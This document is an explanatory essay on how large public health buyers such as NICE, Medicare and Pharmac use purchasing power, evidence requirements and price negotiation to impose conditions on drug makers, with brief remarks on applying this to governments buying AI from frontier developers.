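# Large public buyers as enforcers of safety standards on AI vendors

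## What gives a large buyer power to set conditions

A large public buyer is a government body, or a health service funded by taxes or public insurance, that buys so much of a product that its makers will change the product or their own conduct to keep the sale. Most of the well-documented examples are health systems. Several buy most of the medicines and devices used in their country, and they have used that position to get clinical studies, lower prices, factory inspections and years of follow-up from companies that had not offered them. Governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) too, and *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Sarkesian and Doty, 2021) proposed using federal purchasing to influence the companies that sell it. Whether that could work on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, depends on where a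 buyer's power comes from.

### Regulators and buyers

A buyer can only decline to pay for a product, whereas a regulator can forbid its sale to anyone. If a medicines regulator withholds a licence, the company may not market its drug to any hospital, insurer or private patient in the country. A company that turns down a buyer's terms breaks no law and can still sell the product to other customers.

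A buyer has that weaker sanction, but it can ask about things that a regulator does not. Licensing bodies want evidence that a drug is safe and that it works. Many health systems also require the extra health to justify the extra cost, which Walker, Sculpher and colleagues (2012) call a "fourth hurdle" in *Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access*. Trials designed to win a licence often leave that question open, because they reveal little about how a drug compares with existing treatments in everyday use. Health systems answer it through health technology assessment (HTA), a formal review of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs that informs or determines public funding. *Connecting minds and catalyzing collaboration* (2025) reproduces the definition that the main associations in the field agreed in 2020, under which HTA "uses explicit methods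 to determine the value of a health technology". An unfavourable HTA report gives the buyer a reason not to fund a drug, but does not make the drug illegal.

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or one so large that sellers have few other customers. *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022) traces the term to the economist Joan Robinson. In the textbook version, a single buyer faces many small sellers and lowers the price by buying less. Patented medicines don't fit this model well because each has only one seller, so a strong buyer negotiates with a strong seller. The buyer then gets better terms by threatening not to buy, and if the threat works, it doesn't have to buy less. In the broad sense, buyer power is a customer's ability to obtain, by either method, terms that a seller would not otherwise offer.

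### What buyers ask for

Buyers can set four kinds of conditions. A buyer can demand evidence before purchase, such as a trial against the best existing treatment. It can bargain over price, including refunds when the drug fails to help a patient. It can insist on an audit, an outside check of whether the company's practices and records match its claims or duties. And it can impose duties that continue after purchase, such as reporting faults or entering all treated patients in a registry, a database used to follow them over time.

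Evidence and price usually concern one product, while an audit may also cover the company behind it. Contracts can go further still. May and Lee note that powerful purchasers sometimes insist that a supplier stop supplying other firms, which has nothing to do with the goods delivered. The only limit on how far such terms extend beyond the product is what the seller is willing to sign.

The timing of payment also matters. Walker and colleagues point out that once a health system pays for a treatment, the maker has less reason to fund further studies, doctors may think a trial unethical, and patients who can already get the drug may not volunteer for one. In their example, a new treatment yields an average of 7.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life in full health), after subtracting the health that its cost takes from other patients, while the old treatment yields 7. But the new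 treatment is better in only one of four equally likely scenarios, and a buyer who knew which scenario was true could average 8.25 by choosing the better treatment each time. Paying at once gains current patients 0.5 of a QALY each, while perfect evidence would gain future patients another 0.75. Real studies leave some uncertainty, so 0.75 is an upper limit. If early payment would prevent the study, the buyer may do better to hold off on paying, even for a treatment that it expects to be good.

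Withdrawing a treatment after a health system has adopted it is also hard, because staff have trained on it, clinicians have formed habits around it, and patients and politicians object to its removal. A duty that starts after purchase therefore needs a sanction short of complete withdrawal, such as paying only for patients enrolled in an approved study.

### The seller's choice

A company does not have to like a condition to accept it. It accepts when complying costs less than the profit it would lose by walking away:

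*C* < *P* − *O* + *S*

Here *C* is the cost of complying and *P* is the profit from the deal. *O* is the seller's outside option, or what it would have without a deal. A factory that could sell the same goods to someone else has a good outside option. *S* is the deal's effect on the seller's profits from other customers, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose a health service would use a drug for 2,000 patients at £5,000 each a year, and each patient's annual supply costs £200 to make. The company's profit would be 2,000 × £4,800, or £9.6 million a year. Assume for now that the company can sell the drug to nobody else in the country and that the deal has no effect abroad, so *O* and *S* are zero. If the health service demands a £3 million study first, the company would recover the money in under four months of sales and should run the study. A £15 million study would take about 19 months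 of sales to pay back, so it makes sense only if the company expects to keep the business at least that long. A rival drug or an expiring patent could end it sooner. If there is also an even chance that the study fails and the health service buys nothing, the payback period for the £15 million doubles to more than three years.

Price cuts come out of the same profit that pays for safety work. Cutting the price from £5,000 to £3,500 costs the company £3 million a year, as much as repeating the smaller study annually. At £1,700, the company's yearly profit is £3 million, and even the smaller study would use all of it. A buyer that has already bargained the price down close to cost leaves the company little profit to pay for safety work.

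The term *S* can outweigh all the other terms. Suppose a second country treats 20,000 patients with the drug at £20,000 each, and its government decides to pay no more than the lowest price abroad. Selling to the first health service at £5,000 would cost the company £300 million a year in the second country, against a gain of £9.6 million. The company would refuse the sale even if the first buyer attached no conditions. *S* can also make a sale more attractive, as when a study done for one buyer satisfies several others.

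Something like the bad case may be under way in Europe. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Access to new medicines in Europe* (2015) defines external reference pricing as using prices in other countries to set or negotiate a price at home. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to bring a version of it to the United States, where drugs cost far more. European launches of new drugs fell about 35% over the next ten months, according to a market analysis cited in Reuters' *Drugmakers delay some European launches* (2026). The American company Insmed put off selling an anti-inflammatory drug in Germany, citing uncertainty over US pricing. *Most-Favored-Nation pricing meets Joint Clinical Assessment* (2026) reports that launches in eleven EU countries fell 37.8%, from 527 in the twelve months before the order to 328 in the twelve months after, compared with a 10.5% fall in the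 United States. In those eleven countries, launches of rare-disease drugs fell only 9.9%, while all other launches fell 46.1%. Companies protecting American prices would be expected to delay rare-disease drugs less, because many of these drugs earn most of their value outside the United States.

The evidence is only suggestive. New European drug laws and national cost-cutting fall in the same period and may also have contributed to the decline. IQVIA's *Tracking MFN's impact on innovative medicine launches* (2026) says it is too early to attribute the decline, and reports that launches in the largest European markets have tended to follow American ones by about ten months. Because of that lag, comparing European and American launches over the same twelve months provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

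### Controlling entry and holding a share of revenue

A buyer's share of the seller's revenue can understate its power. The invented health service pays £10 million a year, which is 1% of the company's revenue if it sells £1 billion of drugs worldwide. But hardly any patient will find £5,000 a year privately, so without the health service the company sells almost nothing in that country and loses nearly all of the £9.6 million. Inderst, in *The Economics of Buyer Power*, calls a buyer that controls access to a local market a "gatekeeper" and argues that bargaining power depends on the total loss each party suffers when talks fail. May and Lee likewise expect a purchaser to be strong when it is the only route to the final consumer, and add that sellers are most exposed when their costs hardly vary with sales. Drugs are an extreme case, since the company has already paid for the research and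 each further sale is nearly all profit.

A buyer can also take a large share of a seller's output and still have little power over it. If a manufacturer has a full order book and is producing at capacity, a customer that takes a fifth of its output has little leverage in threatening to leave, because the manufacturer can sell that fifth to the next customer in the queue and lose little or nothing.

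A gatekeeper's power is limited by the profit a company can make from the market it controls. The invented health service can get a £3 million study. It cannot get the company to rebuild its factories around the world for £200 million, because giving up one small country would cost the company much less. To make a demand on that scale, the buyer needs to account for a large share of the company's whole business or act with other buyers who want the same thing. Frontier AI developers can sell to businesses and consumers without going through a public payer, so a government has to rely far more on its share of their revenue.

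### When a refusal is believable

All of this assumes that the buyer really would refuse to buy. May and Lee point out that take-it-or-leave-it offers work only if the purchaser can credibly threaten to buy nothing. Sellers know that a health service does not want to deny people a useful drug, so they can wait for it to give in.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people, was for years an enormous buyer without the power to refuse. The 2003 law that created its main drug benefit prohibited it from negotiating prices, setting them, or drawing up a single list of covered drugs, as a senator recalled in the Congressional Record (2019). When another senator proposed in 2007 to let the government negotiate, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected a "negligible effect on federal spending", as quoted in the Senate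 Finance Committee's *CBO Repeats* (2007), a statement by an opponent of the plan. *CBO's Model of Drug Price Negotiations* (Adams and Herrnstadt, 2021) explains that, in general, the government has very little leverage if failed talks have no meaningful consequences for the manufacturer.

Their own paper models a later bill under which a company that refused to agree would have paid a tax starting at 65% of the drug's sales and rising to 95%. CBO expected any such company to leave the American market rather than pay. Modelled prices fell by 57% to 75%, though a price ceiling written into the bill caused much of that drop. The tax would also have applied to every sale of the drug in the country, and an ordinary customer, unlike a government, can't impose a tax.

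That bill never became law, but the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 did, and it gave Medicare the authority to negotiate. In November 2026 CMS's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program* announced prices for 13 drugs that would have cut Medicare's net spending on them in 2025 by about 45%, or 33% after allowing for discounts that companies already pay under another scheme. Companies agreed to prices for nine of the drugs during the talks and accepted the agency's written final offers for the other four. *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Gilead agreed to take 37% off its HIV drug Biktarvy, a cut it expects to reduce sales by about $1.5 billion. The deal was still worth accepting because Medicare spent $4 billion on Biktarvy in 2025.

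A large buyer needs the legal authority to refuse a purchase, but its threat to refuse must also be credible. Adams and Herrnstadt observe that in a single negotiation both sides prefer any agreement to none, so no threat to walk away looks credible. A buyer that will negotiate over many drugs has a reason to reject one bad offer, because accepting it would invite more. Publishing the standard that drugs must meet gives a health service a further reason to refuse, since an exception for one company becomes a precedent for all the others. Published rules also help sellers. May and Lee warn that unpredictable behavior by buyers, such as demanding retrospective discounts, makes it harder for suppliers to forecast returns and so discourages innovation. Inderst doubts that strong buyers generally discourage innovation, since a large customer may help to pay for development and can keep pressure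 on suppliers.

A capped budget makes a buyer's threat to refuse believable, because paying too high a price would do more harm than good. Walker and colleagues assume a health service with a fixed budget, in which every £20,000 of new spending deprives other patients of one quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A drug that adds two QALYs is worth buying for anything under £40,000. At £60,000, buying it would take three QALYs from other patients to provide two.

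Substitutes matter because they improve the buyer's outside option. In the example of the invented drug, say the next-best treatment costs £1,800 a year and the new drug's extra health is worth £8,000 to the health service. The buyer then gains from any price below £9,800, the company gains from any price above £200, and splitting the gain evenly gives a price of £5,000. If a competitor launches an equally good drug at £1,800, the most the buyer should pay falls to £1,800 and the even split falls to £1,000, although the original drug works as well as before.

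Political cover is harder to measure. Tuoi Tre News' *Big pharma taps UK playbook to pressure European capitals on drug prices* (2026) describes drug companies threatening to withdraw investment from European countries that resist their prices, after the same tactic had succeeded in Britain. These threats put pressure on ministers more than on the buyer. A cancelled laboratory takes nothing from a health service's drug budget, but it deprives the country of jobs and tax revenue, and ministers can order the health service to pay the higher price. Letting an expert body decide under published rules gives ministers a reason to stay out of individual cases, though they can usually still change the rules.

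## NICE and NHS England: evidence and price conditions for medicines

In 1999 the British government gave an expert body, now called the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the job of judging whether new treatments were worth their cost. The buyer is the National Health Service (NHS), which is funded by taxes and treats most patients in the country. But when NICE recommends a drug, regulations oblige the NHS in England to pay for it, so companies bring their evidence and their best price to NICE.

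### How NICE appraises a drug

The company first submits the main evidence, usually its trial results and a computer model of the drug's cost and the health it will add over patients' lives. An academic group independent of NICE then reviews the submission. NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2018) describes this arrangement, which NICE still uses. An independent committee weighs the submission and the review, hears from doctors and patients, and publishes a draft for comment before it decides. Companies and other participants can appeal.

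The academic reviewers can change the result substantially. In 2024 NICE ruled on Enhertu, a breast cancer drug made by AstraZeneca and Daiichi Sankyo, for advanced tumours with low levels of a protein called HER2. NICE's *Committee discussion* describes a trial of 557 people in which those on Enhertu lived longer than those on chemotherapy. The committee accepted this finding, but the reviewers objected to the comparison because 52% of the chemotherapy patients had taken eribulin, which NICE recommends only as a third treatment. The company re-ran its analysis without the patients whose chemotherapy did not match NHS practice, which removed more than 30% of its sample.

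The company and the reviewers also disagreed about survival after the trial ended. The company's curve implied that Enhertu would still be protecting patients more than ten years later, although nearly all of them would have stopped taking it and seen their cancer progress long before. The committee thought this implausible and used the reviewers' less optimistic curve, but it sided with the company on patients' quality of life after their cancer progressed.

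The committee can recommend a drug for everyone its licence covers, or only for certain patients. It can also allow temporary use while the company gathers better data, limit the drug to research with no duty on the NHS to pay, or refuse it. Under NICE's manual (NICE, 2022, last updated March 2026), the NHS normally has three months to start paying for a drug after a full recommendation. This duty limits the NHS's discretion, but it also gives companies a reason to meet NICE's conditions, because they know the NHS will pay if they satisfy the committee.

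Each of these decisions concerns one drug for one purpose. Enhertu has gone through separate appraisals for different kinds of breast cancer, and none gave NICE a say in how AstraZeneca runs its laboratories or what it sells elsewhere.

### The cost-effectiveness ratio

The committee's central number is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost of a drug divided by the extra health it brings:

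ICER = (cost with the new drug − cost with existing care) ÷ (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with existing care)

Since April 2026 NICE has compared the result with a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Below the range, the committee normally recommends the drug. Within it, the committee considers how certain the estimate is, whether the model leaves out any benefits, and how the drug would affect health inequalities. The further the result is above £35,000, the stronger the case for the drug has to be. NICE is more generous for some diseases. The committee multiplied Enhertu's QALYs by 1.2 because of the cancer's severity, and for very rare diseases NICE accepts between £100,000 and £300,000 per QALY.

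A hypothetical cancer drug has a list price of £48,000 for a course of treatment, saves the NHS £8,000 in hospital care per patient, and adds one QALY. Its extra cost is £40,000 per QALY, so it will probably fail. If the company offers a confidential discount of 25%, the price falls to £36,000 and the extra cost to £28,000 per QALY. That is in the lower half of the range, where the drug has a good chance of passing.

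Weak evidence makes the necessary discount larger. Suppose the trial was short and the committee believes the drug adds only 0.8 of a QALY. At £36,000 a course, the ratio is now £35,000, the top of the range, where the committee wants more certainty than a short trial can give. To get back to £28,000 per QALY, the company would have to cut its price to £30,400. A longer trial that proved the full QALY would therefore be worth £5,600 a patient to the company, which gives it a financial reason to do the research even though NICE has no power to order it.

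Omalizumab, an asthma drug, went through a similar but less tidy process. NICE's committee rejected it in a draft decision, *Asthma (severe, persistent, patients aged 6+, adults)* (2012). According to NICE's *Omalizumab for treating severe persistent allergic asthma* (2013), independent assessors had found that adding the drug to standard care raised an adult's lifetime costs from £33,218 to £72,938 at list price, and raised QALYs from 13.66 to 14.13. That comes to £83,822 per QALY. The result depended heavily on the death rate from severe asthma, which was not well known. With a higher rate from another study, the same model gave £46,029. The assessors then looked only at patients who needed steroid tablets constantly or in frequent courses, used the higher death rate, and counted the harm done by the steroids. For this group the cost per QALY was £32,229, still just above £30,000, then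 the top of the range.

The manufacturer offered a confidential discount, and NICE approved the drug for that narrower group. Fierce Pharma's *NICE says yes to treatment for asthma in final draft guidance* gives the final figure as £23,200 per QALY. The discount accounts for only part of the last drop in this figure, because the £23,200 came from the manufacturer's model after the assessors had corrected it. Still, the company got a lower price and fewer patients than it had asked for, and it had to argue over the death rates it had used with people who had built a rival model.

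External reference pricing gives companies a reason to keep these discounts secret. A secret discount lets the NHS get a low price without lowering the list price abroad, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the calculations. NICE has published a long discussion of Enhertu's survival curves, for example, but the cost-effectiveness ratios remain confidential.

### When a company refuses

In 2024, NICE's committee was willing to accept a cost of about £30,000 per QALY for Enhertu. The company's own estimate was below that, but the committee's assumptions gave a considerably higher figure, even after all the discounts on offer. NICE asked for a better price and promised a rapid review, possibly within weeks, if it received one, but the companies did not offer a new price. About 1,000 patients went without the drug. A further round of talks also failed, and Fierce Pharma's *England's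 NICE turns down cancer drug Enhertu* reports the companies' reply that 19 other European countries were already paying for it.

NICE had approved 21 breast cancer treatments in a row before refusing this one. The refusal left everyone involved worse off, but it made NICE's threat to refuse more believable in later negotiations. The companies may also have been thinking about later negotiations, because NICE's threshold is public and buyers in other countries could work out roughly how low a price had to be for NICE to approve a drug, even if the discount was secret.

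Refusing a drug over its price can also discourage its maker from submitting evidence for other uses. Daiichi Sankyo later told NICE that it would not submit evidence for using Enhertu at an earlier stage of treatment, because it thought the drug unlikely to be cost-effective for the NHS. A company that expects to fail on price has no reason to go through an appraisal, so the health service loses the evidence as well as the drug. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines that it evaluates, around 70 a year. That rate is consistent with companies usually lowering their prices to an acceptable level, but drugs whose makers never submit evidence don't count against it.

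### The Cancer Drugs Fund

In 2010 England created the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or had not yet appraised. Chamberlain, Owen-Smith and colleagues (2014) point out in *Professional experiences of accessing cancer drugs in the NHS* that the fund dropped cost-effectiveness as a condition of access. *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund* puts the original budget at $256 million a year and spending at $359 million in 2013, $436 million in 2014 and $598 million in 2015/16.

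Patients got little for this money. In a 2017 study, Aggarwal and colleagues examined the fund's list as of January 2015, which held 29 drugs for 47 uses. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* quotes their conclusion that most of those uses rested on studies that "reported minimal to no benefit in survival". The fund did not make its payments depend on a new study that might have settled whether the drugs helped. It also weakened NICE by giving companies a good outside option, in the terms of the earlier formula. If NICE refused a cancer drug, the maker could still sell it to the NHS without lowering its price or providing better data.

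Cancer drugs often reach the market before anyone knows whether they prolong life, and the fund was a response to this problem. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* looked at drugs that the American regulator had given early approval based on preliminary evidence. Of 52 uses that both the European regulator and NICE had reviewed, 43 lacked overall survival data at the time. The evidence for these drugs was weaker than for cancer drugs in general, because the sample included only drugs approved on preliminary evidence.

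In July 2016 NHS England and NICE took over the Cancer Drugs Fund and turned it into a form of managed entry agreement, a contract that funds a new treatment on conditions about price, data or results. The NHS had already tried such an agreement for multiple sclerosis drugs, with prices meant to depend on results. The fund now accepts a drug only if it could plausibly be cost-effective at the agreed price, if new data could settle the doubts NICE's committee has named, and if those data can arrive within a reasonable time, which the current manual sets at up to five years. The data may come from trials already under way or from NHS patients taking the drug.

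While the company gathers this evidence, the NHS pays a temporary price for the drug from a separate budget. NICE then appraises the drug again. If NICE rejects it, patients who have not started treatment can't get it. This partly solves the withdrawal problem, because everyone knows from the start that the funding is temporary, and patients already on the drug can keep taking it. By March 2018 NICE had referred 36 drugs for 53 uses to the new fund. These figures only count drugs entering the fund, and its worth depends on whether NICE is willing to refuse drugs that doctors have been prescribing for years.

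The new arrangement also puts more pressure on the company to finish its studies. Under the old fund, the company was already being paid, so a disappointing trial could only hurt it. Under the new fund, the company must convince the committee by a set date, and if it produces no evidence, it has no case for permanent funding.

### Rebates, tariffs and a higher threshold

NICE deals with one drug at a time. A separate scheme, the Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth (VPAG), limits the total bill by making companies pay back a percentage of their sales of branded medicines to the NHS. The rate for newer medicines reached 22.9% in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *Changes to UK's VPAG*, and rates for older ones ranged from 10% to 35%. A company could therefore discount a newer medicine to win NICE's approval and then pay back more than a fifth of its discounted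 sales.

Companies fought the rebates and the threshold together, and threatened to take their investment out of Britain, the tactic that Tuoi Tre News says they have since tried elsewhere in Europe. The US government pushed in the same direction. It holds that other rich countries pay too little for new drugs and leave Americans to fund the research, and it could put tariffs on British medicines. On 1 December 2025 the two governments announced a deal. USTR's *U.S.-UK Pharma Pricing Arrangement* (2026), the text released by the US Trade Representative, contains these British commitments:

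| | Before | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's standard range, per QALY | £20,000–£30,000 | £25,000–£35,000 |
| Rebate on newer medicines | 22.9% in 2025 | No more than 15% while the current scheme lasts |
| Net price of newly launched medicines | – | 25% higher from April 2026 |
| Spending on new medicines, share of GDP | 0.3% in 2026 | 0.35% by the end of 2028, 0.6% by 2036 |

In return, the United States promised no new tariffs on British medicines until 19 January 2029, provided that all the major British drug companies sign and keep pricing and tariff agreements with the US government. It also promised that Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, will not base its price for a new drug on the British price when that is the lowest among the countries compared. This should make companies less reluctant to launch drugs in Britain at a discount.

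For the invented cancer drug, the old upper limit of £30,000 per QALY allowed a price of £38,000 a course. The new limit allows £43,000, so the company can charge £5,000 more on the same evidence. If £20,000 spent elsewhere in the NHS buys one QALY, as Walker and colleagues assumed in their example, other patients lose a further quarter of a QALY for each patient treated at the higher price. NICE expects the new range to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year, a small addition to 70. The bigger effect may be on drugs NICE would have recommended anyway, because their makers can now hold out for higher prices.

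NICE backed Enhertu in September 2026. The higher threshold range helped, but it wasn't the only change. pharmaphorum's *NICE finally backs Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer* (2026) reports that NICE had also adopted a new way of scoring quality of life, which tends to favour drugs that extend life. IBTimes UK's *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal* (2026) reports a new commercial agreement with the makers. Because the terms of that agreement are secret, outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on concessions by the companies rather than on the higher threshold. The industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

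Estimates of the cost vary widely. The government puts it at about £1 billion over the current spending period, while Pulse's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines* cites an estimate of £3 billion a year. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* reports that the government has budgeted for spending on branded medicines to rise by £3.3 billion, or 25%, between 2025/26 and 2028/29, though some of that rise might have happened without a deal. The most alarming figures, from an analysis in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, are £45 billion diverted from patient care and 229,000 excess deaths in England, as reported in Morning Star's *Campaigners call on Burnham to 'red card' pharma deal with US* (2026). The estimate of deaths assumes that the money would come out of other NHS care, and it depends on how much health that care would have produced.

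Ministers have not published their own impact assessment. The government says publication could harm policy work, international relations and commercial interests, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026). On 15 September 2026, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the public spending watchdog to investigate (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). Dearden (2026), a campaigner, wrote in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* that opponents were taking the government to court. The higher range was still in use in November 2026. Either government can end the deal with six months' notice. Britain has promised to replace the rebate scheme by January 2029.

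### A buyer facing a foreign government

NICE's rules help it maintain a refusal when a company objects. They were little help against the US government, which directed its tariff threat at ministers, who took the power to change the committee's threshold. A critique published by Bangor University (2026) calls this "a far-reaching structural change". NICE's chief executive had already said, when NICE announced the new range, that government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. They can both be right, because the move was legitimate but also showed every drug company that anyone with enough to offer a minister can negotiate the threshold.

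American pressure also benefited foreign suppliers. Enhertu's makers, which are based in Britain and Japan, gained from the higher range as much as any American company did. The American government had leverage because Britain sells medicines to the United States. A country with no drug exports would have been harder to threaten in this way, although its smaller market might have given it less power over the companies.

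Britain gave up far more on price than on evidence. Companies still have to submit their trials and models, academic reviewers still scrutinise them, and the committee can still reject a medicine or fund it for a limited period while data come in. Evidence conditions may be easier to defend, since a foreign government can't easily complain that a buyer wants to know whether a product works. Even so, the deal limits NICE's methods to some extent. Britain agreed not to offset the promised price rise with larger discounts, including those in managed access agreements, or with "increased or overly burdensome access barriers" that reduce the use of new medicines. A demanding new evidence rule that kept drugs out of the NHS could give Washington grounds to object under the clause on access barriers, whatever the rule's purpose.

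Most frontier AI developers are American, so a British or European government that set conditions for them could face similar pressure. The medicines deal suggests that such a government would do better to ask for test results than for a lower price, and better still to ask for tests that American agencies also want.

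## Pharmac in New Zealand: one buyer with a fixed budget

New Zealand is closer than England to a monopsony for medicines because one agency, Pharmac, both decides which drugs to fund and manages a fixed budget for them. Pharmac says it is the only agency in the world that does both. The government set it up in 1993, when New Zealand was paying higher prices than Australia for publicly funded drugs. If a company has a licence from Medsafe, the separate medicines regulator, but no deal with Pharmac, it can sell only to patients who find the money elsewhere.

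Pharmac's budget for the year to June 2027 is NZ$1.806 billion, according to its *2026/27 Statement of Performance Expectations*. (All amounts in this section are in New Zealand dollars.) The budget pays for vaccines and for the drugs that pharmacies and public hospitals supply. Pharmac dominates its home market, but the Pharmac Review Panel (2022), which independently reviewed the agency, calls New Zealand "a tiny purchaser by global standards". A drug company could therefore lose all its sales there with little effect on its business.

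### Why a refusal is believable

The law requires Pharmac to stay within its budget, so money it spends on one drug can't be spent on another. In 2022 the Pharmac Review Panel put the cost of funding every drug on Pharmac's waiting list at more than $400 million a year. By Pharmac's assessment, the best third of the list would cost an average of $8,850 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the worst third $250,000. A million dollars would therefore buy about 113 QALYs in the best third and four in the worst. If Pharmac spent that million on a drug offered at $50,000 per QALY, it would get 20 QALYs, more than 90 fewer than it could get from the best third.

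Unlike NICE, which has a published threshold, Pharmac compares each drug with the others it could buy, so a drug can be good value and still go unfunded. If Pharmac overpays for one drug, patients lose out who are waiting for specific drugs that its staff have already assessed and ranked. Companies know this, so they are more likely to believe a refusal.

### Rankings, tenders and bundles

Companies, doctors and patients send Pharmac more than 100 funding applications a year. Committees of clinicians review the evidence, and staff then put each application on one of three lists. Drugs that Pharmac would like to buy go on the "options for investment" list, in order of priority. Drugs that are no better than existing treatments go on a second list, and Pharmac will fund them only if they add nothing to its costs. The third list holds applications that Pharmac expects to decline. Pharmac's *Prioritisation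 activity in the June quarter* (2026) counted 162 applications on the first list at the end of June.

Pharmac keeps the order of that list secret. Suppose drug A would add 500 QALYs and drug B 300, and both makers ask for $5 million. A is the better buy until its price reaches about $8.3 million, where it costs as much per QALY as B. If A's maker knew this, it could ask for about $3.3 million more. The secrecy also keeps patients from knowing whether their drug is next or last.

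For drugs whose patents have expired, Pharmac runs an annual tender and usually offers the winner exclusive supply of the publicly funded market. Suppose three companies each sell a third of a million packs at $3, and a pack costs $1 to make. Each earns about $667,000. If one of them wins the whole market at $1.80 a pack, it earns $800,000 despite the 40% price cut, and its rivals lose their publicly funded sales. Without exclusivity, the same cut would leave it with $267,000 unless it took customers from the others. The Pharmac Review Panel found that some companies offer savings before their patents expire, to keep a drug out of the tender.

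Reference pricing extends some of this competition to drugs that are similar but not identical. The buyer groups drugs that have similar effects and pays the price of the cheapest one for each drug in the group. A company that charges more must persuade patients to pay the difference. Unlike external reference pricing, this method compares drugs within one country.

In a bundle, a company cuts the price of an old drug to get a new one listed. Suppose a company already sells Pharmac $8 million a year of an old drug and wants $6 million for a new one, but Pharmac has only $3 million to spare. If the company takes $3 million off the old drug, Pharmac's bill rises by $3 million and the company's sales rise from $8 million to $11 million. The company also keeps a high price on the new drug, which matters if other countries use New Zealand's price as a reference. But a bundle can move a drug ahead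 of others that Pharmac ranked higher. Pharmac's *Prioritisation* acknowledges that the agency doesn't always fund applications in order.

### What New Zealand pays

The Pharmac Review Panel compared list prices for the ten medicines that New Zealanders were prescribed most. Six of them are below, in New Zealand dollars per 100 tablets or capsules:

| Medicine | New Zealand | Australia | Canada | England |
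|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) | 1.23 | 4.94 | 15.36 | 1.43 |
| Omeprazole (stomach acid) | 2.07 | 14.33 | 20.16 | 3.67 |
| Metoprolol succinate (blood pressure) | 4.83 | 40.91 | – | – |
| Aspirin | 1.09 | 1.59 | 4.67 | 0.81 |
| Amoxicillin (antibiotic) | 4.50 | 7.15 | 5.92 | 4.08 |
| Paracetamol | 2.48 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 4.30 |

Of the ten medicines, nine had an Australian price, and New Zealand was cheaper for eight of those nine. Metoprolol cost less than an eighth as much as in Australia. New Zealand was cheaper than England for five medicines out of eight, which is still a good result for a small and distant buyer, given that England has more than ten times as many people. Under Pharmac's tender rules, its list prices for these drugs are the true prices, whereas foreign list prices may not include discounts, so the real gaps could be smaller.

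There is much less evidence on patented drugs because companies insist on confidential rebates. The panel cites one comparison of 16 medicines in New Zealand and 16 European countries, which found that New Zealand's list prices were within the European range. The panel also thought Pharmac's claims were too optimistic. Pharmac reported savings of $6 billion between 1993 and 2018, but it measured them against historical prices, and drugs get cheaper everywhere when patents expire. Nobody has calculated how much further and faster prices fell because of Pharmac, which would be the useful figure.

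### Shortages and brand switches

Atorvastatin and metoprolol, two of the drugs with the lowest prices relative to Australia, both ran out in 2015 and 2016. The Pharmac Review Panel reports that the shortages affected hundreds of thousands of patients. Low prices may not have caused the shortages, but when one company supplies a drug to a whole country, a problem at that company can leave every patient on the drug needing a substitute at once. The panel also saw an advantage in sole supply, because a company with guaranteed sales can plan its stock better.

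A shortage burdens patients even when the drug doesn't run out. To stretch supplies, Pharmac may tell pharmacies to hand out smaller quantities, such as a week's worth at a time. Each extra trip takes time and money, and the panel found that this is hardest on disabled people, Māori, Pacific peoples and people in rural areas.

Pharmac uses its contracts to limit the risk of shortages. Most suppliers must keep at least two months' stock in New Zealand and warn Pharmac of possible shortages. If a supplier runs short, it must pay the extra cost of finding another source, and Pharmac can also charge it for the health system's costs. Pharmac sought such payments 26 times in the six years to June 2020. Pharmac can therefore penalise a supplier for failing to meet its post-market obligations without dropping the drug. But suppliers that face too much risk may withdraw their products, leaving fewer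 bidders for the next tender.

A new tender winner can also mean a new brand for every patient. In the year to June 2021, Pharmac switched the brands of 26 medicines, and its chief executive or her delegates made all 26 decisions without the board. Switches are riskier for epilepsy than for most conditions, because a small change in the amount of drug in the blood may bring back seizures in some patients. RNZ reported that Pharmac switched an epilepsy drug against Medsafe's advice (linked from RNZ's *Pharmac head defends drug agency's funding*). Pharmac has since added a round of public consultation, aimed especially at patients, on brand changes in the annual tender (Pharmac, 2026).

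### The cost of saying no

Pharmac sets no deadline for funding a drug. In July 2026 it introduced a target of 18 months for assessing new applications, but the target covers only the time until it ranks the drug. After that, the drug can stay on its ranked list indefinitely. In December 2025 Pharmac dropped a plan to change how it manages the list, partly because patients wanted drugs to stay there to keep up hope of future funding.

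Pharmac's refusals to fund cancer drugs now harm patients more than they used to. The Pharmac Review Panel describes a 2016 study that found 35 cancer drugs funded in Australia but not in New Zealand, and 13 funded only in New Zealand. Just three of the 35 clearly improved both overall survival and the time before the cancer progressed, so New Zealand patients were not missing much benefit. By 2022 the country's cancer agency had counted 72 drugs that Australia funded and New Zealand either didn't fund or didn't fund for the same cancers. It identified 19 gaps in the treatment of solid tumours alone where patients were probably missing a substantial benefit. The two studies counted differently, so the gap did not necessarily double, but the 2022 gap is much harder to defend as careful buying.

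When a health service refuses to fund a drug because of its price, some patients try to pay for it themselves. A statement in Scoop's *Response To Pharmac Announcement* describes breast cancer patients raising tens of thousands of dollars for drugs, or going without.

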